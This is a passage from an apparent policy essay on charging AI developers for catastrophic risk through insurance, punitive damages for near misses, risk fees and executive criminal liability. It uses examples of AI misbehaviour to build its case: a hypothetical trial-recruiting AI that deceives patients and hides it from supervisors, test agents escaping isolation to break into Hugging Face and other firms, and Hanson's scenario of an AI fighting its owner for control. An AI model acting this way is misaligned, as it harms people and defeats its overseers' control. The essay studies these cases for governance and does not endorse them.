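| $9 trillion, enough for full payment with the company's own assets | $9 billion | 0.1% |

Even if the insurer did not see what precautions the company took, insurance would not make the company much more careless about a catastrophe, because a $20 billion policy would barely reduce the $1 trillion it stood to lose. Insurance is more likely to make it careless about accidents it could pay for itself. A company with $2 billion of cover would lose nothing directly from a $2 billion accident. The law could prevent this by making the company pay the first part of every claim.

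A premium would not slow a race. In the earlier two-firm example, going fast added 2 percentage points of risk and was worth $400 billion to a company. With $20 billion of cover, the extra risk would add $400 million to the premium, a thousandth of the gain.

The insurer's main power would be to refuse cover, but it might not want to use it. Trout reports that insurers would charge roughly 6% to 10% of the sum insured even for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At 10%, the insurer would earn $200 million a year on a $2 billion policy, so it would expect a profit from any developer with less than a 10% annual chance of a claim. It would therefore expect to profit from insuring a developer with a 5% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, a risk the public would find intolerable. The insurer would also gain nothing from a precaution that cut the damage from $10 trillion to $1 trillion,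 because it would pay $2 billion in either case.

Trout hopes that precautions against the insured disasters will also prevent the larger ones. This hope has the same limits as the earlier hope that liability for smaller accidents would reduce the risk of extinction.

### Pricing something that has never happened

Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, but they have sometimes priced other risks without such a record. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers put the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core at about one in 400 per year of operation, while a government report had put it at one in 20,000. According to Trout, later accident data showed that the insurers' estimate was closer, though their premiums may also have included a margin for uncertainty.

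Insurers do much worse with dangers they haven't thought of. Life insurers plan for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, while insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Insurers already know that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon, so they can at least try to model that risk, but they may not have imagined the accident that happens.

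Insurers would also struggle to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Trout discusses this objection, which the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and his co-author Josephine Wolff base on insurers' experience with hacking. He replies that insurers could still set premiums by the scale of a company's operations. This would discourage dangerous activity without rewarding care, like the policy for the hauliers whose precautions nobody could see. Insurers could also make particular safeguards a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do when they require a second step at login.

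The speed of AI development makes such conditions harder to write. A developer may replace its best model several times during a one-year policy, whereas a nuclear engineer can inspect much the same reactor for decades. An insurer could demand to examine each model before release, but that would miss much of the danger if the company was already using the model internally to build the next one, as companies approaching the self-improvement threshold do. Cover would have to begin during training, and inspectors would need continuous access.

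AI losses may also happen at the same time. An insurer can cover thousands of houses because they rarely burn down on the same day, but thousands of businesses may rely on one AI model with a hidden flaw. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world and cost insurers an estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion, which they absorbed easily. A disaster a thousand times as large would exhaust much of their capital and probably also reduce the value of the investments they needed to sell to pay claims.

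### Catastrophe bonds and mutual insurers

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put up, say, $1 billion and receive high interest. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of their money goes towards the losses. Because the investors pay at the start, the money is already available when it is needed. Alphabet used these bonds for earthquake cover in 2020.

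Catastrophe bonds suit earthquakes better than AI. A seismometer can establish whether an earthquake was strong enough to trigger payment, whereas people might argue for years about whether an AI system caused a disaster. Investors also like earthquake bonds because earthquakes rarely crash the stock market, which an AI catastrophe easily could. And the interest on a bond is often fixed for several years, so a developer that became careless after selling one would not pay a higher rate. The whole catastrophe bond market was worth roughly $50 billion in 2025. Even if one AI company could raise that much, it would cover only 0.5% of the cost of a $10 trillion catastrophe.

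A mutual insurer, which its customers own, offers more. Suppose there are five AI companies worth $1 trillion each, and each agrees to pay up to $100 billion if any of them has an accident. Victims of an accident at one company could then collect up to $400 billion more from the other four. If the mutual could see and control each member's precautions, it would cut the risk at each company from 1% to about 0.7%. This is the shared liability from the previous section, set up by contract and with an insurer that inspects its members. The mutual's money is just as vulnerable to a disaster that turns the public against all AI companies.

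Developers already employ most of the people who understand these systems, and could lend some of them to the mutual. Trout's 2024 paper describes how peer pressure worked in the nuclear industry, where members of the mutual Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited must join an institute that inspects their plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute went to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs. If an AI mutual had that kind of power, it could matter more than the mutual's money. But nuclear utilities rarely compete for the same customers, while an AI company might suspect that a rival's engineers had come to copy its work.

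### Proposals in 2026

No law requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophes appears to have passed by late 2026. In August, the only enacted law on the law firm Steptoe's (2026) selective list of federal AI legislation was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. California's main law on advanced AI, S.B. 53, requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that S.B. 53 does not focus on liability, unlike an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

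Recent proposals in Congress have focused on inspection. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require large developers to undergo independent audits and produce transparency reports.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers compulsory insurance to letting developers choose their own auditors. Unlike those auditors or the private certifying bodies that Ball proposed, an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges the risk, but only up to the sum insured. In a catastrophe costing trillions, a misjudgement would cost the insurer almost as little as it would cost an auditor.

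Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens if nobody will sell the required insurance. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. When tankers carrying Iranian oil lost access to it, they could not unload, and Iran's exports collapsed, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. A strict insurance requirement for AI developers could similarly stop American companies from training new models. Trout regards that as a failure, though someone who thinks the race is too dangerous might welcome it. Foreign developers would be free to continue, so a government worried about China would probably lower the requirement or provide the missing insurance itself, for a fee.

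## Can a company be charged for a catastrophe that has not happened?

A court or government can charge a company for creating a risk even if the catastrophe never happens. If a disaster would leave nobody able to pay or collect, the company has to pay beforehand. Requiring a fee before a company trains a model also stops companies with too little wealth to pay it from training the model.

The charge could be extra damages after a near miss, a fee for government cover, or a tax on risk. A government could instead require precautions.

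### Damages for what nearly happened

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. Too few people volunteer, so the system deceives or coerces others and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 patients, who each lose $100,000. Ordinary damages would be $10 million, but the company could not have been sure that the failure would be so limited. If the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the company would owe another $2 billion in punitive damages (damages beyond the victims' own losses), or $20 million per patient.

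The same method can put a price on the risk of extinction. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil supposes that training and deploying a system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8.2 billion people would be a loss of $82,000 trillion. The company would owe a millionth of that, or $82 billion.

A formula divides the sum among the people who can sue:

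S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

S is one victim's share of the punitive damages, and N is the expected harm that no court could make anyone pay for, here $82 billion. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total loss that courts can compensate. EP measures how much precautions against the victim's injury would also reduce the larger danger. It is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of extinction, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk of extinction by only 10%. EA is the average of EP across all the injuries.

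Suppose half of the $10 million loss fell on patients whom the system deceived, and half on patients who received the wrong dose because of a clerical error. The first half has a measure of 1 and the second has a measure of 0.2, so the average is 0.6. The deceived patients would therefore share about $68 billion and the others about $14 billion. Preventing the deception matters more than preventing the clerical error because a system that lies to complete a drug trial may also lie about something more important.

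Under this formula, a company that has fewer small accidents still owes the same total in punitive damages, divided among fewer victims. To owe less, it has to reduce the larger danger. But if it eliminates every small accident, nobody can sue and it pays nothing. Weil acknowledges in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that companies might fix the visible failures without making a catastrophe less likely.

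### How many warnings the rule needs

A company deciding whether to deploy a system would multiply any award by the chance of having to pay it. If the drug trial had only a one-in-ten chance of ending in a successful lawsuit, the company would expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. To charge for the whole risk, the court would have to award $20 billion. Weil's formula gives $20 billion if CT is the loss the company should have expected beforehand, which would be $1 million. But he also suggests using the loss that actually occurred, which would leave the award at $2 billion.

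The larger awards soon exceed what a company can pay. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there were only ten, he expects punitive damages to do little about the most extreme risks. A company that could pay $1 trillion could be charged for a $10 trillion disaster if there were ten near misses per catastrophe, but charging it for human extinction would require 82,000 near misses per catastrophe.

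The rule also weakens as a system becomes more dangerous. Even if a near miss were certain, the award would exceed $1 trillion once the risk of extinction passed about one in 82,000. A company already past that point would owe nothing extra for making its system more dangerous.

For smaller catastrophes, the rule could slow a race. In the earlier two-firm example, going fast is worth $0.4 trillion to a company and adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a $30 trillion catastrophe. Suppose the company has $1 trillion to lose, and a near miss is certain to lead to an award covering the $29 trillion it couldn't pay. Going fast would then add $0.58 trillion to the award, more than the company would gain, so it would slow down. Ordinary liability would not make it do so. But if the chance of having to pay the award fell below about two-thirds, the company would go fast.

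A lawsuit could also make a company more reckless before the verdict. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing ruinous damages might race even harder, gambling for resurrection like a leader who is losing a war.

### Why companies might hide near misses

Reporting a near miss warns others of a danger, but under Weil's rule it could cost the company billions of dollars. Ramakrishnan argues that any liability for harm discourages developers from investigating and disclosing what their systems have done. This matters especially in AI, where regulators and the public depend on developers to discover the risks. Even without a rule like Weil's, OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after recording it internally.

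Legislators could make concealment more expensive. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for harmful incidents, report them, or employ independent investigators. If hidden near misses came to light half the time, total damages for hiding one would have to be at least twice those for reporting it to deter concealment. If the award for a reported near miss were $82 billion, that would be $164 billion, more than many companies could pay. Independent investigators with continuous access would help more, because they would make near misses harder to hide.

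### What American courts would allow

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a merely careless company would not have to pay them. The US Constitution also limits their size. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a $145 million punitive award to a couple who had received $1 million in compensation. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. At nine times their compensation, the 100 patients in the drug trial could get $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5% of the $2 billion that Weil's rule requires.

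In 2007 the court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. Weil's rule would go further and charge defendants for harm to outsiders that never happened. In a 1993 decision more favorable to his rule, the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages over a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage.

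In the AXRP interview, Weil says that courts are unlikely to make such a large change. A state legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, and a statute would give companies clear notice, which might address some of the constitutional concerns. Companies would also know before training a system what they might owe, whereas a court can announce a new rule only after somebody has suffered harm.

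### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson offers a simpler calculation in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson expects many near misses for every such disaster, and would make companies strictly liable for them and require insurance. The damages would be

D = (M + H) × F^N

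H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that legislators would choose. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself,
- it acted as an agent,
- it could do a wide range of tasks,
- it deceived people intentionally,
- its owner monitored it negligently,
- its values changed greatly,
- it fought its owner for control of itself, or
- it stole other people's property.

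In the drug trial, H is $10 million. Suppose M is $1 million and three conditions apply: the system acted as an agent, it deceived people, and its owner monitored it badly. The damages would be $88 million if F is 2, about $1.4 billion if F is 5, and $11 billion if F is 10.

In the AXRP interview, Weil says Hanson wanted a formula that limits the discretion of judges and juries. Weil objects that the formula gives every condition equal weight and that many of the conditions are matters of degree. If F is 10, a finding that a system was "sort of" improving itself could multiply the damages by ten. But the formula doesn't require an estimate of the chance of extinction, though legislators would need some idea of that chance to choose F sensibly. They could do this once instead of leaving it to every jury.

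### What OpenAI might have owed for the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated. Better containment would probably have prevented the breach and made worse escapes less likely, so the breach looks like the kind of near miss that Weil's rule is meant to cover.

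Suppose the breach cost Hugging Face $10 million (an invented figure) and nobody else could sue. The size of that loss wouldn't affect the punitive damages, because Hugging Face, as the only victim, would receive all of them. The award would depend on the probability of catastrophe that a reasonable developer would have estimated when it started the test.

| Chance of the catastrophe | Award if the catastrophe is extinction | Award if it is a cyberattack costing $10 trillion |
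|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | $82 million | $10,000 |
| One in a million | $82 billion | $10 million |
| One in 10,000 | $8.2 trillion | $1 billion |

An $82 billion award would be about 7% of OpenAI's latest valuation, while $8.2 trillion would be more than six times as much as the company's valuation. To choose between them, Weil would have experts consider each way a catastrophe could happen and estimate how likely it was that the system could cause it, and how likely the system was to do so if it could. If these probabilities were one in 100 and one in 10,000, the chance of that kind of catastrophe would be one in a million. Experts could also run the same agents in a simulation to see whether they would attack a power grid as readily as they attacked Hugging Face.

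Weil thinks juries could get this roughly right, and that random errors wouldn't matter much because companies respond to the award they expect. That is reasonable if estimates differ by a factor of two, but here they could differ by a factor of 100,000, so a few extreme verdicts would determine the average. If nine juries in ten put the probability of extinction at one in a billion and the tenth put it at one in 10,000, the average award would be about $820 billion, almost all of it because of the tenth jury.

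Under current law, OpenAI would probably owe far less. If Hugging Face lost $10 million and proved recklessness, damages of nine times its loss would be $90 million. Hugging Face might struggle to win any compensation at all. Ramakrishnan discusses a model that repeatedly enters someone's database without destroying data or damaging anything, but forces the owner to spend money on investigation and protection. He concludes that existing tort law offers no remedy for this, although a person who did the same might be committing a crime. Hugging Face's chances of compensation would therefore depend partly on whether the agents damaged anything.

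### Fees before training

Trout proposes charging developers before they train a model, so the charge would not depend on a near miss. The government would promise to cover harm from catastrophes that private insurers can't. In return, anyone training a model above a certain size would pay a fee based on the risk. Officials would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate in a regular survey how likely each was.

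Experts might answer carelessly or dishonestly, so Trout would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives her own answer and predicts how others will answer. She earns more if her answer is more common than the experts predicted.

Suppose the survey asks whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. On average the experts predict that 25% will answer yes, but 40% do. The score for each answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. People who answered yes score ln(40/25), or 0.47, and people who answered no score ln(60/75), or −0.22.

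This rewards honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. An expert who has seen alarming test results has reason to think some colleagues have seen similar ones and that everyone else will underestimate how many are worried. She therefore expects her honest answer to be surprisingly common. The argument works only if she thinks enough of the others will be honest too.

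Developers have a reason to understate the risk because they pay the fee. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. A developer could then affect only its rivals' fees, which might tempt it to exaggerate the risk. He would therefore have independent experts make up most of the respondents, fine collusion and reward whistleblowers. The method can make experts say what they believe, but it can't correct a mistake they all share. Trout accepts that it needs more testing.

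He would spend some of the money on safety research, through a scheme that gives more to projects with many contributors. To find a project's total funding, officials would add up the square roots of the contributions and square the result. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. This would favour research that several companies find useful.

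### Taxing risk

A tax on risk would work like Trout's fee but without the promise to cover harm. AXRP's interview with Weil compares it with a carbon tax. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, so a government can tax emissions without knowing who produced them or why. But Weil wants to tax only dangerous AI systems, and two models of the same size can pose very different risks, depending on how carefully their developers trained and tested them.

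In the earlier worked example, a company with assets of $1 trillion spends $23 billion on care and runs a 1% risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. A tax of $90 billion would cover the expected harm that it couldn't pay for. If the tax depended only on the size of the model, the company would train the model only if it was worth more than $123 billion, its full cost to society. But the company would take no more care, because extra care wouldn't reduce the tax.

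Trout recommends basing his proposed fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The fee could therefore have the same weakness unless the survey also asked about each developer's safeguards. The government's promise to pay could make this worse by covering damages the company could have paid itself.

### Charges or safety rules?

A safety regulator can act before a near miss and without collecting any money. Shavell compared regulation with liability in 1984 and found that the choice between them depends on four things. Liability has an advantage if companies know more than officials about the risks. It is also cheaper to run, because courts act only after somebody has suffered harm. Regulation has an advantage if companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

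AI companies know more than officials, but the two points in favour of regulation are very strong for catastrophes. Even an imperfect rule could help in the worked example. The table assumes that Weil's awards and the taxes cover only the harm the company couldn't pay for, and that a catastrophe would cost the company $600 billion even without lawsuits.

| Measure | Company's spending on care | Risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe |
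|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $23 billion | 1% |
| Weil's awards, if a near miss and payment are certain | $46 billion | 0.1% |
| Weil's awards, if there is a one-in-ten chance of having to pay | $29 billion | 0.53% |
| Tax that falls as the company takes more care | $46 billion | 0.1% |
| Tax on the size of the model alone | $23 billion | 1% |
| Full government cover, with a fee based on size alone | $18 billion | 1.7% |
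| Safety rule that requires $30 billion of care | $30 billion | 0.5% |

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that tort law should play a subsidiary role, partly because of the judgment-proof problem and partly because cases can take years. But tort law can fill the gap until regulation arrives, and afterwards it can give companies a reason to do more than the rules require. Companies may also find it harder to influence than a single agency, because many courts apply it.

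Weil replies that regulators can require only precautions that already exist, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe. A company that expects to pay for every risk has a reason to look for new precautions or wait for better ones. He adds that regulators also have to estimate the danger before a system has failed, whereas a jury can learn from the failure.

That is true, but regulators can often manage with a much rougher estimate. A test that costs $100 million and cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth would be worth requiring if that risk is above about one in 80 million. Officials who disagree about whether the risk is one in a million or one in a hundred should therefore all require the test. A jury with the same disagreement would have to choose between awards of $82 billion and $820 trillion under Weil's rule.

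Regulators have no such advantage when nobody can name a precaution that works. In that case, they could require developers to get approval before training or releasing a system, as drug companies must before selling a medicine. Weil accepts that such approval may be necessary if near misses are rare. A developer would have to show that its system was safe enough, and wait if it couldn't.

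## Would personal or criminal liability for executives reduce the risk?

The threat of prison could make AI executives more careful, because it can deter people who don't have enough money to pay for a catastrophe. It would work best as a penalty for breaking a clear safety rule, such as a ban on training a model without approval. A law that punished executives only after a catastrophe would deter them much less, and it wouldn't deter them at all from risking extinction.

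### Why prison reaches people whom fines cannot

Executives would also be judgment-proof in a catastrophe. An executive with $1 billion could pay only 0.01% of a $10 trillion loss, even if her company's shares kept their value. Shavell argued in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (1985) that prison is justified when people have too little wealth for fines to deter them. Otherwise a fine is better, because prison costs the public money and doesn't compensate victims.

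It is less obvious why the state should punish employees when it can punish their company. *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement* (Segerson and Tietenberg, 1992) showed that under ideal conditions it makes no difference whether the company or the employee pays a fine. If the company pays, it penalises careless employees through their wages. If employees pay, they demand higher wages for taking the risk, so the company bears the cost.

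In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) explained one reason corporate liability may not make employees careful enough. A company can dismiss a careless engineer and perhaps sue her for her savings, but it can't do much more. If she has $300,000 and could cause $1 billion of harm by skipping a tedious check, those penalties may not deter her, but the state can also threaten her with prison.

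That argument is about a company that wants its staff to be careful, whereas a judgment-proof AI company itself wants to take too little care. In the earlier worked example, the company with assets of $1 trillion saves $14 billion overall by spending $23 billion on care instead of the efficient $46 billion. If the law required the full $46 billion but the only penalty was a fine on executives who ignored the requirement, the company could repay their fines out of the savings.

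It is harder to compensate someone for going to prison. Jones's welfare formula, in which extra consumption matters less as people get richer, can be used to estimate roughly how much money it would take. Suppose an executive consumes $400,000 a year, has 40 years left to live, and values a year in prison half as much as a year of freedom. A conviction would mean 20 years in prison.

| Chance of going to prison | Extra consumption she would want each year |
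|---|---|
| 0.5% | $38,000 |
| 1% | $84,000 |
| 3% | $436,000 |
| 5% | $2.8 million |
| Above about 6% | No amount would be enough |

A company saving $14 billion could easily afford the sums in the first four rows, so a long prison sentence that courts rarely impose would change little.

Prison also has an advantage in a race, because the threat of it only has to outweigh what a company's leaders personally gain from speed. In the two-firm example, a charge has to exceed the $400 billion that the company itself gains. Even so, a founder who badly wants to be first, or who distrusts her rivals, might risk prison.

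### Who pays when an executive is sued

Executives rarely pay damages themselves. Delaware law lets a company reimburse an executive for damages she owes to outsiders if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving the company's interests. The company can also buy her insurance, even for claims it isn't allowed to reimburse. In *Outside Director Liability*, Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) looked for cases in which outside directors of American public companies, meaning directors who don't work there, had paid from their own pockets, and found 13 over about 25 years.

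A catastrophe could bankrupt the company and make its promise to reimburse an executive worthless. Directors' insurance can pay when the company can't, but it usually excludes claims for injury and property damage, which are the ones victims would bring. The executive might then lose everything she owned. That is a serious threat to someone with wealth outside the company, and New England's bankers lent more carefully when more of their family property was at risk. But companies would press insurers to cover these claims unless the law forbade it, though insurance could not protect an executive from prison.

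### How existing laws hold executives responsible

Several laws already make senior people answer for what their companies do.

| Law | What the authorities must prove | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US responsible corporate officer doctrine, in food and drug law | The officer had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so | One year in prison for a first offence |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | The chief executive or finance chief certified a financial report, knowing that it broke the rules | 10 years in prison, or 20 if the false certification was wilful |
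| UK Senior Managers Regime | The firm broke a rule in the manager's area, and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it | An unlimited fine and a ban from the industry |
| UK offence of causing a bank to fail | A senior manager knew a decision might make the bank fail, acted far below a reasonable standard, and the bank failed | Seven years in prison |

The American officer doctrine began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a Buffalo company that repackaged drugs. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction for shipping mislabelled and substandard drugs, although prosecutors had not shown that he knew about the shipments. In 1975 the court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rats in one of the chain's warehouses, warned him, and found them again. Park said he had left the problem to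 subordinates he trusted. The court held that his position gave him the power to fix the problem, but that an officer without such power would have a defence.

Park's fine was $250. Prosecutors rarely use the doctrine, but courts have since sent people to prison under it. Four executives of the medical company Synthes were sentenced to five to nine months for unauthorised trials of a bone cement, during which three patients died. The owner of an egg company and his son were each sentenced to three months after a 2010 salmonella outbreak made at least 1,900 people ill. There has been far more legal debate about whether the doctrine is fair than research on whether it makes food or drugs safer.

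The doctrine could fit AI well because liability depends on who could have stopped the danger. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that models under testing had broken into other organisations' systems. An executive who knew about one escape and allowed another test without fixing the fault would be in much the same position as Park. But courts have accepted so little proof of fault partly because the sentences were short, and they would probably demand more proof before imprisoning someone for 20 years.

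Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to stop chief executives from claiming ignorance of false accounts. The act made it a crime for them to knowingly certify false financial reports, but prosecutors have seldom used this offence. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the act, was acquitted in 2005 even though his company's former finance chiefs had admitted to fraud.

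Studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act are not very encouraging. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that investors hardly reacted to whether executives had certified their accounts under a similar order from the regulator in 2002. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies manipulated their bookkeeping less after the act, but relied more on real business decisions, such as cutting research, to improve their reported profits. AI executives could likewise meet a requirement to certify testing while moving the danger to something the tests did not cover.

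Even so, a certificate would suit AI in one respect, because prosecutors wouldn't have to prove how dangerous the model was. If a chief executive had to certify that her company had run every required test and reported the results honestly, prosecutors could use the company's records to show that she lied.

Britain's regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Each firm must state which senior manager is responsible for each important part of its business, so nobody can claim that it was someone else's job. Regulators have punished few people under it. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 after the bank moved to a new computer system and locked many customers out of their accounts. He had not done enough to check that a supplier was ready. The rules forbid firms from paying such fines for their managers.

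In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, about 95% of firms said the regime had improved people's behaviour. But firms have good reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the survey did not measure whether banks had become safer.

### Punishing a disaster or a broken rule

In the spring of 2026, Florida prosecutors were investigating whether ChatGPT had helped a student accused of killing two people at Florida State University. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said ChatGPT had answered questions about what type of gun to use and where to find the most students. He said that if ChatGPT were a person, "we would be charging them with murder".

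Since ChatGPT isn't a person, prosecutors would have to find a crime that a human committed. Murder and helping a murderer normally require intent, and nobody at OpenAI is likely to have intended the shooting. A charge based on recklessness would be more plausible if staff did nothing despite knowing that the model gave this kind of help. Prosecutors would also have to show that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the deaths. If they charged only the company, a conviction could bring a fine but not a prison sentence.

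Punishing people only after the harm is a weak way to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a company runs a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a court would convict its chief executive half the time if one happened. Her chance of prison is 0.5%, and an extra $38,000 a year would compensate her for that risk. If the catastrophe were extinction, she would have no chance of going to prison, because no court would be left to convict her.

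Suppose the law forbids the dangerous training run itself, and the authorities catch and convict half of the executives who order one. An executive's chance of prison for ordering the run rises to 50%, and no amount of money would make up for it. Prosecutors can act as soon as someone breaks the rule, just as police arrest drunk drivers before they crash, so enforcement doesn't depend on anyone surviving a disaster.

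In 2010 an explosion at a West Virginia coal mine killed 29 people. A jury later convicted Don Blankenship, who had run the company that owned the mine, of conspiring to break safety rules, and he served a year in prison. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the broken rules caused the explosion, so in principle they could have charged him before it happened, but they investigated only after the deaths. A similar rule for AI would need inspectors who looked for violations before any harm occurred. They could find a very large training run fairly easily from the data centre it needs, but would find it harder to detect a company secretly letting an existing model do its research.

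### The Sanders and Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would punish people for building certain AI systems, even if those systems harm nobody. The bill would ban any system that outperforms humans at most tasks or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would also halt work on systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems.

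Under a proposed US ban on powerful AI, company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could some people acting on their own, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit assets connected with the violation. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary released before the full text, Sanders and Casar also promised a "corporate death penalty", which would force a company to dissolve, and compared the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

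Forced dissolution takes no more from shareholders than bankruptcy does, but it can happen without a catastrophe. If going fast were illegal in the two-firm example, and a dissolved company lost both its assets and the prize, a 30% chance of dissolution would make either company go slowly whatever its rival did.

AI companies might doubt that any government would dissolve them. When a criminal conviction destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, thousands of innocent employees lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Dissolving an AI company worth $1 trillion would also hurt millions of savers. Imprisoning one executive is a more believable threat and affects someone who made the decision.

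The bill was still in committee in early November. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse in January 2027, when that Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only AI that improves itself, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

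### Would executives know what was illegal?

The same article makes a strong objection to the bill's definitions. The bill would also ban any system with a "precursor" characteristic, meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six characteristics listed is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said that today's models can automate research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use.

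A narrower bill would not automatically solve this. The current bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. AI is taking over research gradually, so there may be no clear point at which a company crosses the self-improvement threshold. Reason reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could disagree at length about whether that was a great acceleration.

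American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. Even if such a law survived, it could make executives too cautious, because an executive receives only a small part of the benefit from a new medicine but would serve the whole prison sentence. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects that the ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower costs for families. That objection is stronger against a vague law, because executives would also avoid permitted work close to what the law forbids.

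A law could instead forbid acts that executives can recognise in advance, such as exceeding a limit on computing operations or starting a training run without an inspector's approval. Such rules are cruder, because better methods let companies build a dangerous system with less computing power, so officials would have to keep revising the limits. But it seems much fairer to imprison someone for training a model without a licence than for misjudging what the model could lead to.

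### Would people hide dangers or leave?

Because recklessness requires knowledge of the risk, an executive can protect herself by not finding out. She might cancel a test that could reveal a dangerous ability, or tell staff not to put their worries in writing. American courts can treat people who deliberately avoid the truth as if they knew it, but prosecutors would have to prove that she suspected the risk.

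An AI law could give executives more to fear from hiding a problem than from discovering it. It could protect people who report a near miss quickly, and keep its longest sentences for those who skip required tests or lie about the results. American aviation offers a partial precedent. Its regulator usually waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations to a programme that NASA runs, but not for crimes or accidents.

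Personal liability could also drive away the people most likely to be careful. Someone who thinks a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster has more reason to refuse the top job than someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. In *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*, Naaraayanan and Nielsen (2021) studied a reform in India and found that people became less willing to join the boards of companies with a high risk of legal trouble.

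Liability could drive careful people away, but it also gives a careful executive a reason to demand the power to stop a project as a condition of taking the job, and a good argument for using that power. Some careful people inside the companies want a stricter law. Fortune names a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind among those who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. The law is most likely to drive people away if it punishes honest mistakes, or holds a head of safety responsible for decisions that only the chief executive can make.

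### Would the work move abroad?

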